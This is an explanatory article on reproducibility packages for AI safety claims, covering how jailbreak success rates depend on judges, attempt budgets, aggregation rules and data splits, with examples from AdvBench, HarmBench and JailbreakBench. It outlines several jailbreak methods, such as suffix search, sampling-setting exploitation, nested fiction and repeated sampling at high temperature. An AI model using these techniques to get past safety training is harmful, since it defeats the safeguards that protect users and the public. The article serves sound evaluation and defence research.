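# Reproducibility packages for AI safety claims: data splits, grading scripts and statistical tests

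## What a reproducibility package is and what it can check

A reproducibility package is the set of files that researchers release with an empirical claim so that others can check it. For a claim about the safety of an AI model, a full package contains the test prompts, the model or its exact name and version, the code for any attack and defence, the saved responses, the script that grades them, and the code that turns grades into statistics. These claims are usually percentages. For example, a developer may report the share of harmful requests that a language model refuses, or an academic group may report that a new defence lowers the share of attacks that succeed.

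Leaderboards and papers then compare these percentages as if they depended only on the model. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, a study of automated graders, Bin Safi (2026) points out that any such rate also depends on the requests, the attack, the settings, the grader and the grading instructions. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same, and readers can't tell that this has happened without the files.

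### From a harmful request to a percentage

Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, inputs that lead a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Measurement starts from base prompts, which are harmful requests in plain form, each representing one goal an attacker might have. Public test sets are small, typically 100 to 500 prompts according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025).

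An attack alters the base prompt, such as by rewording it or adding text, and sends the result to a model, which may or may not have a defence. The model's settings include a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and a temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words). The attempt budget is the number of responses, queries or optimisation steps the attack is allowed, and it can range from one response per base prompt to hundreds.

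A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or a second language model that follows written instructions. Around it sits the grading script, the code that turns saved responses into verdicts and verdicts into scores. What comes out at the end is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds that the attack obtained the unwanted behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version, which in slightly simplified form is

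$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ base prompts, $y_{it}$ is the response to attempt $t$ on that prompt, $K$ is the attempt budget, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket contributes 1 if the judge marks any response a success. With $K = 100$, a base prompt on which the attack fails 99 times and succeeds once still contributes 1.

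Readers usually want to know how a model would fare against a kind of attack in general, not just on the prompts in a test set. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, which statisticians call the estimand. To define the estimand, researchers need a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can access and can spend, and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the success criterion, which is what an expert would decide after applying the written policy to the response, from the judge, which approximates that expert's decision, often poorly.

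The final step is a comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers publish a defence and claim that it cuts ASR from 30% to 20% on 200 base prompts. The attack succeeded on 60 base prompts against the undefended model and on 40 against the defended one. The claim rests on a net difference of 20 verdicts, and a statistical test is needed to estimate how easily chance would produce a difference that large.

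### Four checks of rising cost

The easiest way for a sceptic to check this claim is to **re-analyse** it: take the saved verdicts and recompute the statistics. This needs one verdict per base prompt for each version of the model, plus the analysis code. It exposes arithmetic slips, unsuitable tests and wrong denominators. If the 20% turned out to be 36 successes out of 180, because the authors had dropped 20 base prompts on which the defended model crashed, the verdict file would show it. Bin Safi's scripts, for example, rebuild every table and figure of her paper from the released labels in under a minute on an ordinary processor. But re-analysis takes each verdict as given, so it cannot detect a judge's systematic errors.

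**Re-scoring** means grading the saved responses again, with the same judge, another judge or human readers. The reader needs the responses, the base prompts and the grading script. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases gave the attack an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model with a detailed scoring guide gave it 2.7%. They do not fully document which candidate responses each judge received, so the gap is between whole grading procedures, not just between judges. When they read one model's 50 selected responses, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Re-scoring cannot reveal whether the responses came from a misconfigured defence or from an attack weaker than the paper describes.

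A reader **re-runs** an experiment by generating new responses with the original code. This requires the attack and defence code, the model, every setting and enough computing power. The code must also work, and *Benchmark of Benchmarks (2026)* found that repositories for safety benchmarks often need changes before their example scripts run. A re-run can expose missing settings and results that depended on luck. Small differences in settings can change the results considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on one model under several reasonable configurations, varying details such as numerical precision and the template that marks the turns of a conversation, and got attack success rates between 71% and 85%. However, a bug in the original code will affect the re-run too, because the second team runs the same code.

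The check that takes the most work is to **re-implement** the method from its description. It can catch bugs in the original code and results that depend on some detail nobody wrote down. The largest set of evidence on jailbreaks comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents rebuilt 30 published attacks. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual gaps ran from −16 to +20 points, with a mean absolute gap of 5.7. For 22 of the 30 attacks the agents could consult the original code, so these were not fully independent rebuilds. The system also made an extra repair attempt when a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, but not when it overshot, which pushes the average upward.

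In a smaller but more telling experiment in the same paper, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both from the text of the original papers alone and with the help of the original code. The five were not a random sample. Mean ASR was 66.5% from text and 86.3% with code, against 77.0% in the original papers. A reader with only the text might have concluded that the original authors had overstated their results by about ten points, and a reader with the code that they had understated them by about nine. A failed re-implementation therefore doesn't show who made the mistake, and the two sides need the original code to find out.

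A package need not support all four checks, but it should state which ones it does. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation (2026)*, which is not a safety paper, states this separately for each part. The files for one of its two studies let an outsider re-analyze 1,800 recorded outcomes but not regenerate the runs behind them. The files for the other study's main experiment include the original response text, so an outsider can also repeat the scoring.

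The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, defines three older terms for these kinds of checks in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result using the authors' own artifacts (code, data and outputs). Replicability means that an independent group gets the same result using artifacts it developed entirely by itself. Re-running tests reproducibility, and re-implementing tests replicability. Re-analysing and re-scoring are partial tests of reproducibility, because both start from the authors' files and skip the step that generates responses.

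Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because ACM swapped their meanings in 2020 to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Usage still varies. In social science, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) count re-implementation from a paper's text as reproducibility, as long as the data stay the same. It is safer to say what was done, such as re-implementing a method from the paper's text, than to call a result reproducible.

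### How an exact reproduction can be wrong

Statisticians made this point well before language models became a subject of safety testing. *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research* (2013), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, warned that reproducibility "does not guarantee validity or correctness of the analysis". Leek and Peng (2015) gave the same warning in the title of their paper, *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*.

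Bin Safi gave eight language-model graders the same instructions and the same 900 responses to jailbreak attempts. One grader, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is in several ways well suited to a reproducibility package. It is a small open model that researchers can run for free on their own machines, its weights never change, and it was set to choose the most probable word every time, so it gives the same verdicts on every pass. But it found no compliant responses, while her reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 and Claude Opus 5 found 179. The small model still agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses, because most were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

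Anyone who re-scored that set with that judge would get exactly 0% again. Bin Safi did not establish true labels, so the correct figure is still unknown. But human volunteers labelled a sample of 89 responses, and their labels imply a compliance rate of about 28% for the whole set. The sample is small and the estimate is rough, but it makes 0% hard to defend.

The definition of success can be wrong even when the judge applies it perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The study would pass every check, but its result would not measure safety.

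The files in a package also don't establish the history of the experiment. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, observe that volunteers who test a paper's code learn whether it can produce results, not whether it did produce the numbers in the paper. An author could also run an experiment many times and publish the best run with a sound package. Keita and Homan propose that an independent service sign a record of each run, but they concede that runs outside the service would remain undetected.

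### What sets safety claims apart

Unlike an arithmetic test, a jailbreak test has no answer key, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators (2026)* notes that the automated judges in common use encode different definitions of success. Borderline replies are frequent enough for this to matter. For example, a user may ask how to steal card data and the model may explain how to protect it. Bin Safi classified such replies as evasions rather than refusals, and that decision alone raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points on identical text. Without the grading instructions, a reader cannot tell how a paper classified these replies.

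Security claims also face an opponent who can change tactics. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. A defence that resists the attacks in its own package may still fail against the next one. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained against one automated attack. It resisted similar attacks fairly well but remained vulnerable to another that searches for prompts differently. Reproducing the invented 20% would therefore confirm the defence's performance against one attack. The attack code would also let others build the stronger attack that the authors did not try.

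Some test material is dangerous to publish because a successful jailbreak produces text that the model should withhold. Bin Safi's public archive contains labels, grading instructions and scripts, but she restricts access to the responses, so outsiders can re-analyse her study but need permission to re-score it. Publication can also make scores less reliable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (2026)* warns that developers can train models on open prompts and optimise against open judges, which inflates scores without making the models safer.

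Many of the models that people most want to test run only on their developers' servers. Providers update the weights and safety policies of these models without changing the address, according to *Test Before You Deploy (2026)*. *When the Model Retires (2026)* points out that once a provider retires a model, every request to it fails and users cannot keep the old version. Ten of the fifteen models originally named in the prompt-structure study in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions? (2026)* were no longer available by mid-July 2026, so nobody can now run the study as specified. Several of its analyses can still be checked, but only because 293 raw outputs were saved. For hosted models, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops (2026)* concludes that saved outputs can be used to reproduce the paper's numbers, while a re-run tests whether the same procedure gives comparable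 results on whatever the provider serves today.

### The files a sceptical reader would ask for

In the example of the invented defence, a reader who doubted the drop from 30% to 20% would want the files below. The right-hand column gives the easiest check that requires each file.

| File | What a reader could find out | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 400 verdicts, one per base prompt for each version of the model | Whether the counts are 60 and 40, and which prompts changed sides | Re-analyse |
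| Analysis code | How the authors computed the rates and compared them | Re-analyse |
| The 200 base prompts, with their source and the selection rule | Whether the authors tuned the defence on the prompts they tested it with | Re-score |
| All responses, including failed attempts and errors | Whether the defended model refused or merely produced broken text | Re-score |
| Grading script, with the judge's version, instructions and threshold | Whether the judge errs more often on the defended model's style of answer | Re-score |
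| Model weights or dated model name, defence code and all settings | Whether the two versions differ only in the defence | Re-run |
| Attack code and the altered prompts | Whether the attack ran at full strength against both versions | Re-run |
| Threat model, attempt budget and full description of the method | Whether the attacker knew of the defence and had equal attempts against both versions | Re-implement |
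| List of every run, including abandoned ones | Whether the 20% is the best of several tries | None of the four settles it |

Software can collect much of this while the experiment runs. *When No Benchmark Exists (2026)*, a study of how to compare the safety of models without labelled data, used an auditing tool that stored the model names, sampling settings, turn limit, grading instructions, transcript, verdict and score for every run. The records are ordinary text files, and together with the released scripts they are enough to regenerate all the reported results.

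## Stating which success rate was measured

Two papers can both report an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% but measure different things. One model may have complied with 30% of the harmful requests on the first try, while the other may have complied with 30% of them at least once in a hundred tries. The second model is much harder to break. A package therefore needs a written protocol that defines exactly which success rate is being estimated. Researchers should fix this definition before they see any results, because otherwise they can raise the figure by choosing a more generous way to count.

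The protocol has to settle five things:

- the goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the base prompts represent
- the success criterion
- the attacker's conditions, such as whether the attacker may tune the attack on the model under test
- the attempt budget
- the aggregation rule, which combines the verdicts on several attempts into one verdict per goal

The list follows Chouldechova and colleagues, except that it gives the attempt budget an entry of its own.

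The goal distribution matters even when two figures come from the same study. Chouldechova and colleagues object to how researchers often compare ASR across categories of harm and conclude that a model is weaker on, say, adult content than on hate. They argue that nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts between categories, so one set may be much harder than the other. If both sets were samples of what users really ask, the comparison would show which kind of harmful request the deployed system grants more often, but not whether the system is inherently more vulnerable to one kind.

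### What extra attempts do to the rate

Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the goal distribution, $q$ for a goal drawn from it, $y_t$ for the response to attempt $t$, and $s$ for the success criterion, which equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The one-shot success rate is the probability that a single response succeeds:

$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{P}_{q\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(q, y_1) = 1\,\big]$$

The ASR formula in the previous section estimates the any-of-$K$ rate, the probability that at least one of $K$ responses succeeds:

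$$\alpha_K = \mathbb{P}_{q\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(q, y_t) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big]$$

Take a single goal on which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ this gives:

| Attempts ($K$) | All fail | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
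| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 90 | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| 392 | 1.9% | 98.1% |

The attack is no better in the last row than in the first. The formula doesn't hold for an attack that adapts after failed attempts, because its attempts are not independent.

A reader also cannot put a test set's average ASR into the formula, because goals differ in difficulty and one response per prompt does not show by how much. Suppose that the invented defence from the previous section cut the one-shot rate from 30% to 20%. If every base prompt had the same chance of success, ten attempts would raise the two rates to 97% and 89%, and the defence would make little difference against an attacker who kept trying. But if the attack always worked on 60 of the 200 base prompts before the defence and on 40 after it, and never on the rest, the rates would stay at 30% and 20% however many attempts the attacker made.

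### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates (ASRs). The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. As a medical analogy, they describe doctors comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison that no sample size would make valid. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately estimate its own estimand. This condition fails if, for instance, some base prompts are not really harmful, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

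Their main example of incoherence comes from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, without changing the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the paper reported an ASR of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an older attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

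The two figures came from different aggregation rules. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per base prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps on each base prompt, but the judge assessed only one response to the final string. So 0.89 was in effect an any-of-392 rate and 0.31 a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would credit GCG with a success if any of 392 strings from its search succeeded. Their point is that the published figures can't show which attack is more effective, not that GCG would have won.

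They also repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per base prompt under every setting. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many base prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others, and a small chance per attempt is often enough to produce at least one success in 49. Most of the attack's apparent effectiveness therefore came from repeated sampling at settings that made the responses more varied. The result was less clear for the smaller 7B chat model, whose one-shot rate rose noticeably with temperature.

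If repeating a plain prompt succeeds so often, a new attack should have to do better than repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition on the 160 base prompts from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues (2024). That comparison gave each attack about 50 chances per base prompt but gave its no-attack baseline only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the any-of-50 rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

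The 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable because Chu and colleagues used a different judge. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and models at such settings can produce garbled text that a judge may misclassify. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt any attack that has been compared only with a one-shot baseline.

Chouldechova and colleagues had to generate new responses because the existing logs were insufficient for the reanalysis. The papers they reviewed often defined ASR ambiguously, and the accompanying code often lacked the step that computed it. A package that contains only each prompt's final verdict is also insufficient, because a reader needs the verdict on every attempt to recompute ASR under a different aggregation rule.

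Papers also use the same term for different success rates. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one variant of the attack succeeds. In the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak method, "Top-1" means the ASR of the single best template across all goals. If two templates each succeed on a different half of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Giving the formula in the protocol removes the ambiguity.

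### Budgets that reverse a ranking

A larger budget can change how attacks rank, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model, using 50 base prompts. DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction. The other attack, which they call rewriting, has the model rephrase the request repeatedly.

| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
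| Original | 32%, with one response per goal | 64%, with five searches of up to five rounds each |
| Revised | 66%, with five responses per goal | 16%, with one search of up to five rounds |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original set-up and trailed by 50 in the revised one. But the revised set-up cut both the number of starting points for rewriting, from five to one, and most of its responses, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The number of starting points matters because each rewrite builds on the one before, so it affects which wordings the search reaches. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the full experiment, and they don't claim statistical significance. The experiment does show that a ranking of attacks can depend on the protocol, so anyone who publishes a ranking should publish the budgets too.

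Attacks given the same number of responses can still require different amounts of effort. Even in the revised set-up, rewriting needed extra calls to the model to rephrase requests and check for refusals. Other attacks use a second model to draft prompts, or compute gradients, which requires access to the model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues recommend counting each kind of effort separately and, where possible, reporting success at several levels of effort instead of one. Plotting success against the number of attempts would show whether a defence makes an attack impossible or only slows it down.

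Their second experiment shows how steep such a curve can be without an attack. They sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, none of their three judges had found any success. With 100, the judge that follows a detailed scoring guide found at least one success on 50% of the requests, compared with 80% for a trained classifier and 100% for the check for refusal phrases.

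The gap between the judges grows with the budget because errors accumulate just as successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, independently each time, would record a success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts, even if every response had failed. Some of the 100 responses to a request were incoherent text that happened to contain words from it. After inspecting the outputs by hand, Nguyen and colleagues put the true figure at roughly 42% of requests, though they used no fixed criteria and call the estimate informal. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out, but they leave open how much of the rise is an artefact of sampling.

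### Attempts to fix the quantity in advance

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) at Qualcomm found that attack prompts with a published ASR of 80% worked on only about half of their own attempts. They therefore proposed Consistency for Attack Success, a metric that counts a prompt only if all $k$ verdicts on it are "harmful". If each verdict is independently harmful with probability $p$, the prompt passes with probability $p^k$. For $p = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, the probability that all ten verdicts are harmful is 0.1%, while the probability that at least one is harmful is 99.9%.

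The any-of-$K$ rate better describes the risk from an attacker who wants one dangerous answer and can recognise it, because that attacker needs only one success. The all-of-$k$ rate is more useful for someone who needs a prompt to work reliably, such as a tester assembling attack prompts for later use.

It also matters whether researchers repeat the model's response or the judge's verdict. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models and found that ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so this test measured how consistently the judge rated the same response, not whether the model sometimes refused. They separately propose repeating the model's responses while the attack is searching for prompts. Their paper gives the size of the test set as 10 prompts in one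 place and 1,000 in another, so a reader cannot tell how precise the figures are.

Measuring success at large budgets requires many samples, so some researchers predict it instead. Feng and colleagues (2026), whose approach Monteuuis and colleagues adapt, estimate how the chance of success varies between requests and use this to forecast, for example, the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 samples. The forecast depends on attempts being independent, so a protocol should keep it separate from measured rates.

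MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, took a simpler approach in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* and gave the attacker one attempt, consisting of one prompt and one response. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or system prompt, or adapt to the response. For most kinds of harm, under a written standard, a response is a violation if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives actionable help. The model receives each of the 264 base prompts in both original and altered form. The headline figure, the Resilience Gap, is the percentage of safe responses without an attack minus the percentage with one.

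Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. MLCommons also calls its metric ASR, but it measures the share of responses that are unsafe, not the share of goals for which an attack succeeds. If one of eleven attacks on a base prompt succeeded, it would add one violation among eleven responses, whereas an any-of-eleven rule would count the whole goal as a success for the attacker. Comparing the 18.65% with an any-of-$K$ rate from another paper would repeat the mistake of comparing 0.89 with 0.31.

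Some results were hard to interpret even with a fixed definition. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. According to the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, they may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge, whose error rates were still above target, may have misclassified their replies. The average gap in version 0.5 was 19.8 points, but MLCommons warns against treating the drop since then as progress because the models, base prompts, attacks and judge had all changed. It also keeps the specific attacks and the judge's configuration private, so only approved reviewers can recompute the measured quantity, even though its definition is public.

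The benchmark's one-attempt rule makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed. This is a serious omission for any model that the public can query freely, given how far the rate rose over 100 repeats in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Reporting both the one-attempt rate and a curve showing the rate over more attempts would serve most readers better than reporting either alone.

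### When one success is enough

Many red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would say they don't need any of this. They want to find out whether a model can produce a certain kind of output, and one example proves that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues agree and exempt such work from their argument because its purpose is discovery, not measurement. If a company claims that its model never reveals private data, a single verified leak refutes the claim, whether it took one attempt or ten thousand.

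A package for an existence proof can omit the goal distribution and the aggregation rule, but it still needs a success criterion. Someone also has to check that the example meets it, since a long search gives a judge many chances to err. Failure to find an example means little unless the red-teamers report how hard they looked. One success does not show that one model is safer than another, because if enough repetition produces some harmful response from most models, examples will exist for both models in almost any comparison. A claim that a defence cut ASR from 30% to 20% therefore needs both the goal distribution and the aggregation rule.

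### A protocol for the invented defence

The researchers behind that claim could write the following protocol before they run the test. The details are as invented as the defence.

- The claim is that the defence lowers the probability that the attack achieves a harmful goal within ten responses.
- The 200 base prompts are a random sample from a named collection, and the conclusion extends to that collection only.
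- A response succeeds if it gives specific, usable help towards the goal under the attached policy. Failing to refuse is not enough.
- The attacker knows how the defence works and can send text and read replies, but cannot see the weights or change the system prompt.
- Each version of the model gives ten responses per base prompt, including any that the attack uses to improve its wording. The researchers count calls to other models separately.
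- A goal counts as achieved if at least one of the ten responses succeeds. The researchers generate all ten even after an early success, so that another judge can grade the same set.
- A crash or an empty reply uses up an attempt and counts as a failure. All 200 base prompts stay in the denominator.
- As a baseline, each version also receives every base prompt unaltered ten times, under the same settings.
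- The researchers report the success rate after each attempt from the first to the tenth, for both versions, with and without the attack.

The test requires 8,000 responses, half of them for the baseline. Suppose the attack succeeds on 60 goals against the undefended model and 40 against the defended one, as the researchers claimed, but the unaltered prompts succeed on 58 and 39. The reported drop from 30% to 20% would be correct, but the attack would have succeeded barely more often than repeating the unaltered prompts. The researchers would have shown that their defence reduces harmful answers to persistent users, but they would still need a stronger attack to show that it resists jailbreaks.

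## Test prompts and data splits

Besides the 200 base prompts, the researchers in the invented example would need one set of requests to tune the attack, another to train the defence, and human-labelled responses to check the judge. They would also need harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that a model turns down. Without this measure, a model that refuses everything would look perfect, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

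Researchers should divide this data into sets before the experiment, use each item for only one purpose, and publish the item identifiers for each set so that readers can compare the lists. The table gives the likely error when any two of the five sets overlap.

| Sets that overlap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Attack tuning and final test | The attack's settings fit these particular goals, so ASR is higher than it would be on new ones |
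| Defence training and final test | The defence recognises requests from its training, so ASR is lower than it would be on new ones |
| Judge validation and final test | The researchers adjust the judge until it agrees with people on the test responses, so its error rate looks too low |
| Harmless prompts and final test | Refusing the same prompt counts as a success in one measurement and a failure in the other |
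| Attack tuning and defence training | The defended model refuses the tuning prompts whatever the attacker tries, so the attacker learns little and enters the final test with a weak attack |
| Attack tuning and judge validation | The attack may have found wordings that fool the judge on these requests, so the judge's error rate on them is a poor guide to the final test |
| Attack tuning and harmless prompts | The model answers harmless requests anyway, so tuning favours settings that do nothing for a harmful one |
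| Defence training and judge validation | The judge mostly sees refusals that the defence learned by rote, which are easy to grade, so its error rate looks too low |
| Defence training and harmless prompts | The model has learned to answer these very prompts, so over-refusal looks too low |
| Judge validation and harmless prompts | The researchers have already corrected the judge's mistakes on these prompts, so the over-refusal figure looks more reliable than it is |

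Some attacks have to be tuned on the test prompts because the tuning is the attack. GCG, for instance, searches for a separate string for each request. The leak occurs when researchers use the test prompts to make a choice that applies to all requests, such as which template to use. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish in-sample success rates, measured on the prompts that shaped the attack, from transfer rates, measured on new ones. Suppose that 20 templates each have a true success rate of 20% and that their results are independent. The template that does best on 200 base prompts will score about 25% there through luck alone, but only about 20% on 200 new ones.

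The judge is also a partial exception. Labelling a random sample of the test responses is a good way to estimate how often the judge errs on them, as long as nobody adjusts the judge afterwards.

Overlaps are easy to create by accident. In *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defences, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose their judge using 300 labelled examples, 100 of them from XSTest, a popular set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Anyone who uses that judge to grade answers to XSTest is grading items that were used to choose it.

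### Keeping near-duplicates together

Two rows can ask for the same thing in slightly different words, so checking that no row appears in two sets is not enough. Suppose a data file holds 12 harmful requests, covering four goals (A to D) in three wordings each. The defence is a filter that blocks any request worded much like one in its training data and passes everything else to a model that always complies.

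| How the researchers split the file | Training rows | Test rows | Blocked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By row | A1 A2 B1 B2 C1 C2 D1 D2 | A3 B3 C3 D3 | 4 of 4 | 0% |
| By family | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 C1 C2 C3 | D1 D2 D3 | 0 of 3 | 100% |

100% is the right answer because the filter would not stop anyone with a new goal. Most splits would give the 0%, since 459 of the 495 ways to pick four test rows from twelve leave every test row with a sibling in the training set.

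Attack templates need the same treatment. If the researchers wrap each of the 12 requests in five role-play templates, they get 60 rows, and a random split by row will almost certainly put every template on both sides of the split. They must hold out whole families of requests to claim that a defence resists new requests, and whole templates to claim that it resists new attacks.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on real data with classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. He pooled 18 public datasets and scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For one model, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test rows came from the same datasets and 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

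The gap arose partly because many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the label right just by recognising the source. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to name the source reached 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was also large, at 12.5 points, on a group of datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. Some of the gap may not be leakage, because a held-out dataset can contain kinds of attack that the others lack. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a detector still has reason to prefer the lower figure, since future attacks will also differ from the training data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the Gate AI evaluation of detectors uses a similar test, which removes duplicates across datasets and holds out whole datasets.

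### AdvBench and its successors

AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, is the best-known case of duplication in this field. It comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. The researchers wrote 50 instructions by hand, then repeatedly gave five of them as examples to a model without safety training and asked for ten more. The output was very repetitive. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 instructions that contain the word "bomb", so requests about bombs alone can change a score by 4.6 percentage points.

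Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of AdvBench instructions. Over 45% of the instructions were nearly identical to at least one other at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. The gap is very wide, but the exact percentages are only a rough guide because harmful requests share more vocabulary than maths problems do and there is no agreed threshold for a duplicate.

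Some researchers instead use a deduplicated subset of 50 AdvBench prompts, which stops a few popular goals from dominating the score. But if each of the 50 represents a group of similar prompts, the other 470 include near-copies of them, so a defence trained on those 470 has in effect been trained on the test prompts.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published *HarmBench*, a set of 510 harmful behaviours with an official split of 100 for validation and 410 for testing. They forbade tuning on the test behaviours or on any others with the same meaning. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, which Chao and colleagues (2024) checked for uniqueness. Its source field shows that 18 came from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. A defence trained on AdvBench could therefore have already seen up to 18 of the 100 behaviours.

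*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes one way to prevent overlap between data splits. Its 128 harmful training instructions came from AdvBench and two other sets, and its test instructions came from JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The data was filtered so that no instruction appeared in more than one of the training, validation and evaluation sets.

Researchers still use all these collections in 2026, often in part. *SafetyEdit* (2026), an October study of hidden triggers that make a model accept harmful requests, tests on 191 HarmBench requests, on JailbreakBench, and on a version of StrongREJECT without the items that came from AdvBench. Leaving those out matters because 59 of the 256 prompts that guided the method came from AdvBench. The paper reports no overlap between the 256 prompts and the test data, but explicitly does not claim that the six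 test collections are free of overlap with one another. This disclosure is useful because good results on six benchmarks are weaker evidence if the benchmarks share prompts.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) still uses all 520 AdvBench prompts, including near-duplicates, and applies six attacks to each, for a total of 3,120 test inputs.

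### Which prompts a study used

The same 2026 study uses 300 samples from HarmBench, *SafetyEdit* uses 191 requests, and the 2024 refusal study used 159, so a score "on HarmBench" can refer to any of at least three sets. The 159 are easy to recover because the 2024 paper gives its selection rule. It used every "standard" behaviour in the test set and left out those that need extra context or concern copyright.

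Many papers give no such rule. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations on subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and many of the papers documented the selection poorly or not at all. Researchers often have sensible reasons for using a subset, such as saving money, concentrating on harder prompts or dropping bad ones, but each shifts the score differently. In the invented example, the attack succeeded on 40 of 200 base prompts against the defended model, so a subset of 50 could show any ASR from 0% to 80%, depending on which prompts the researchers kept.

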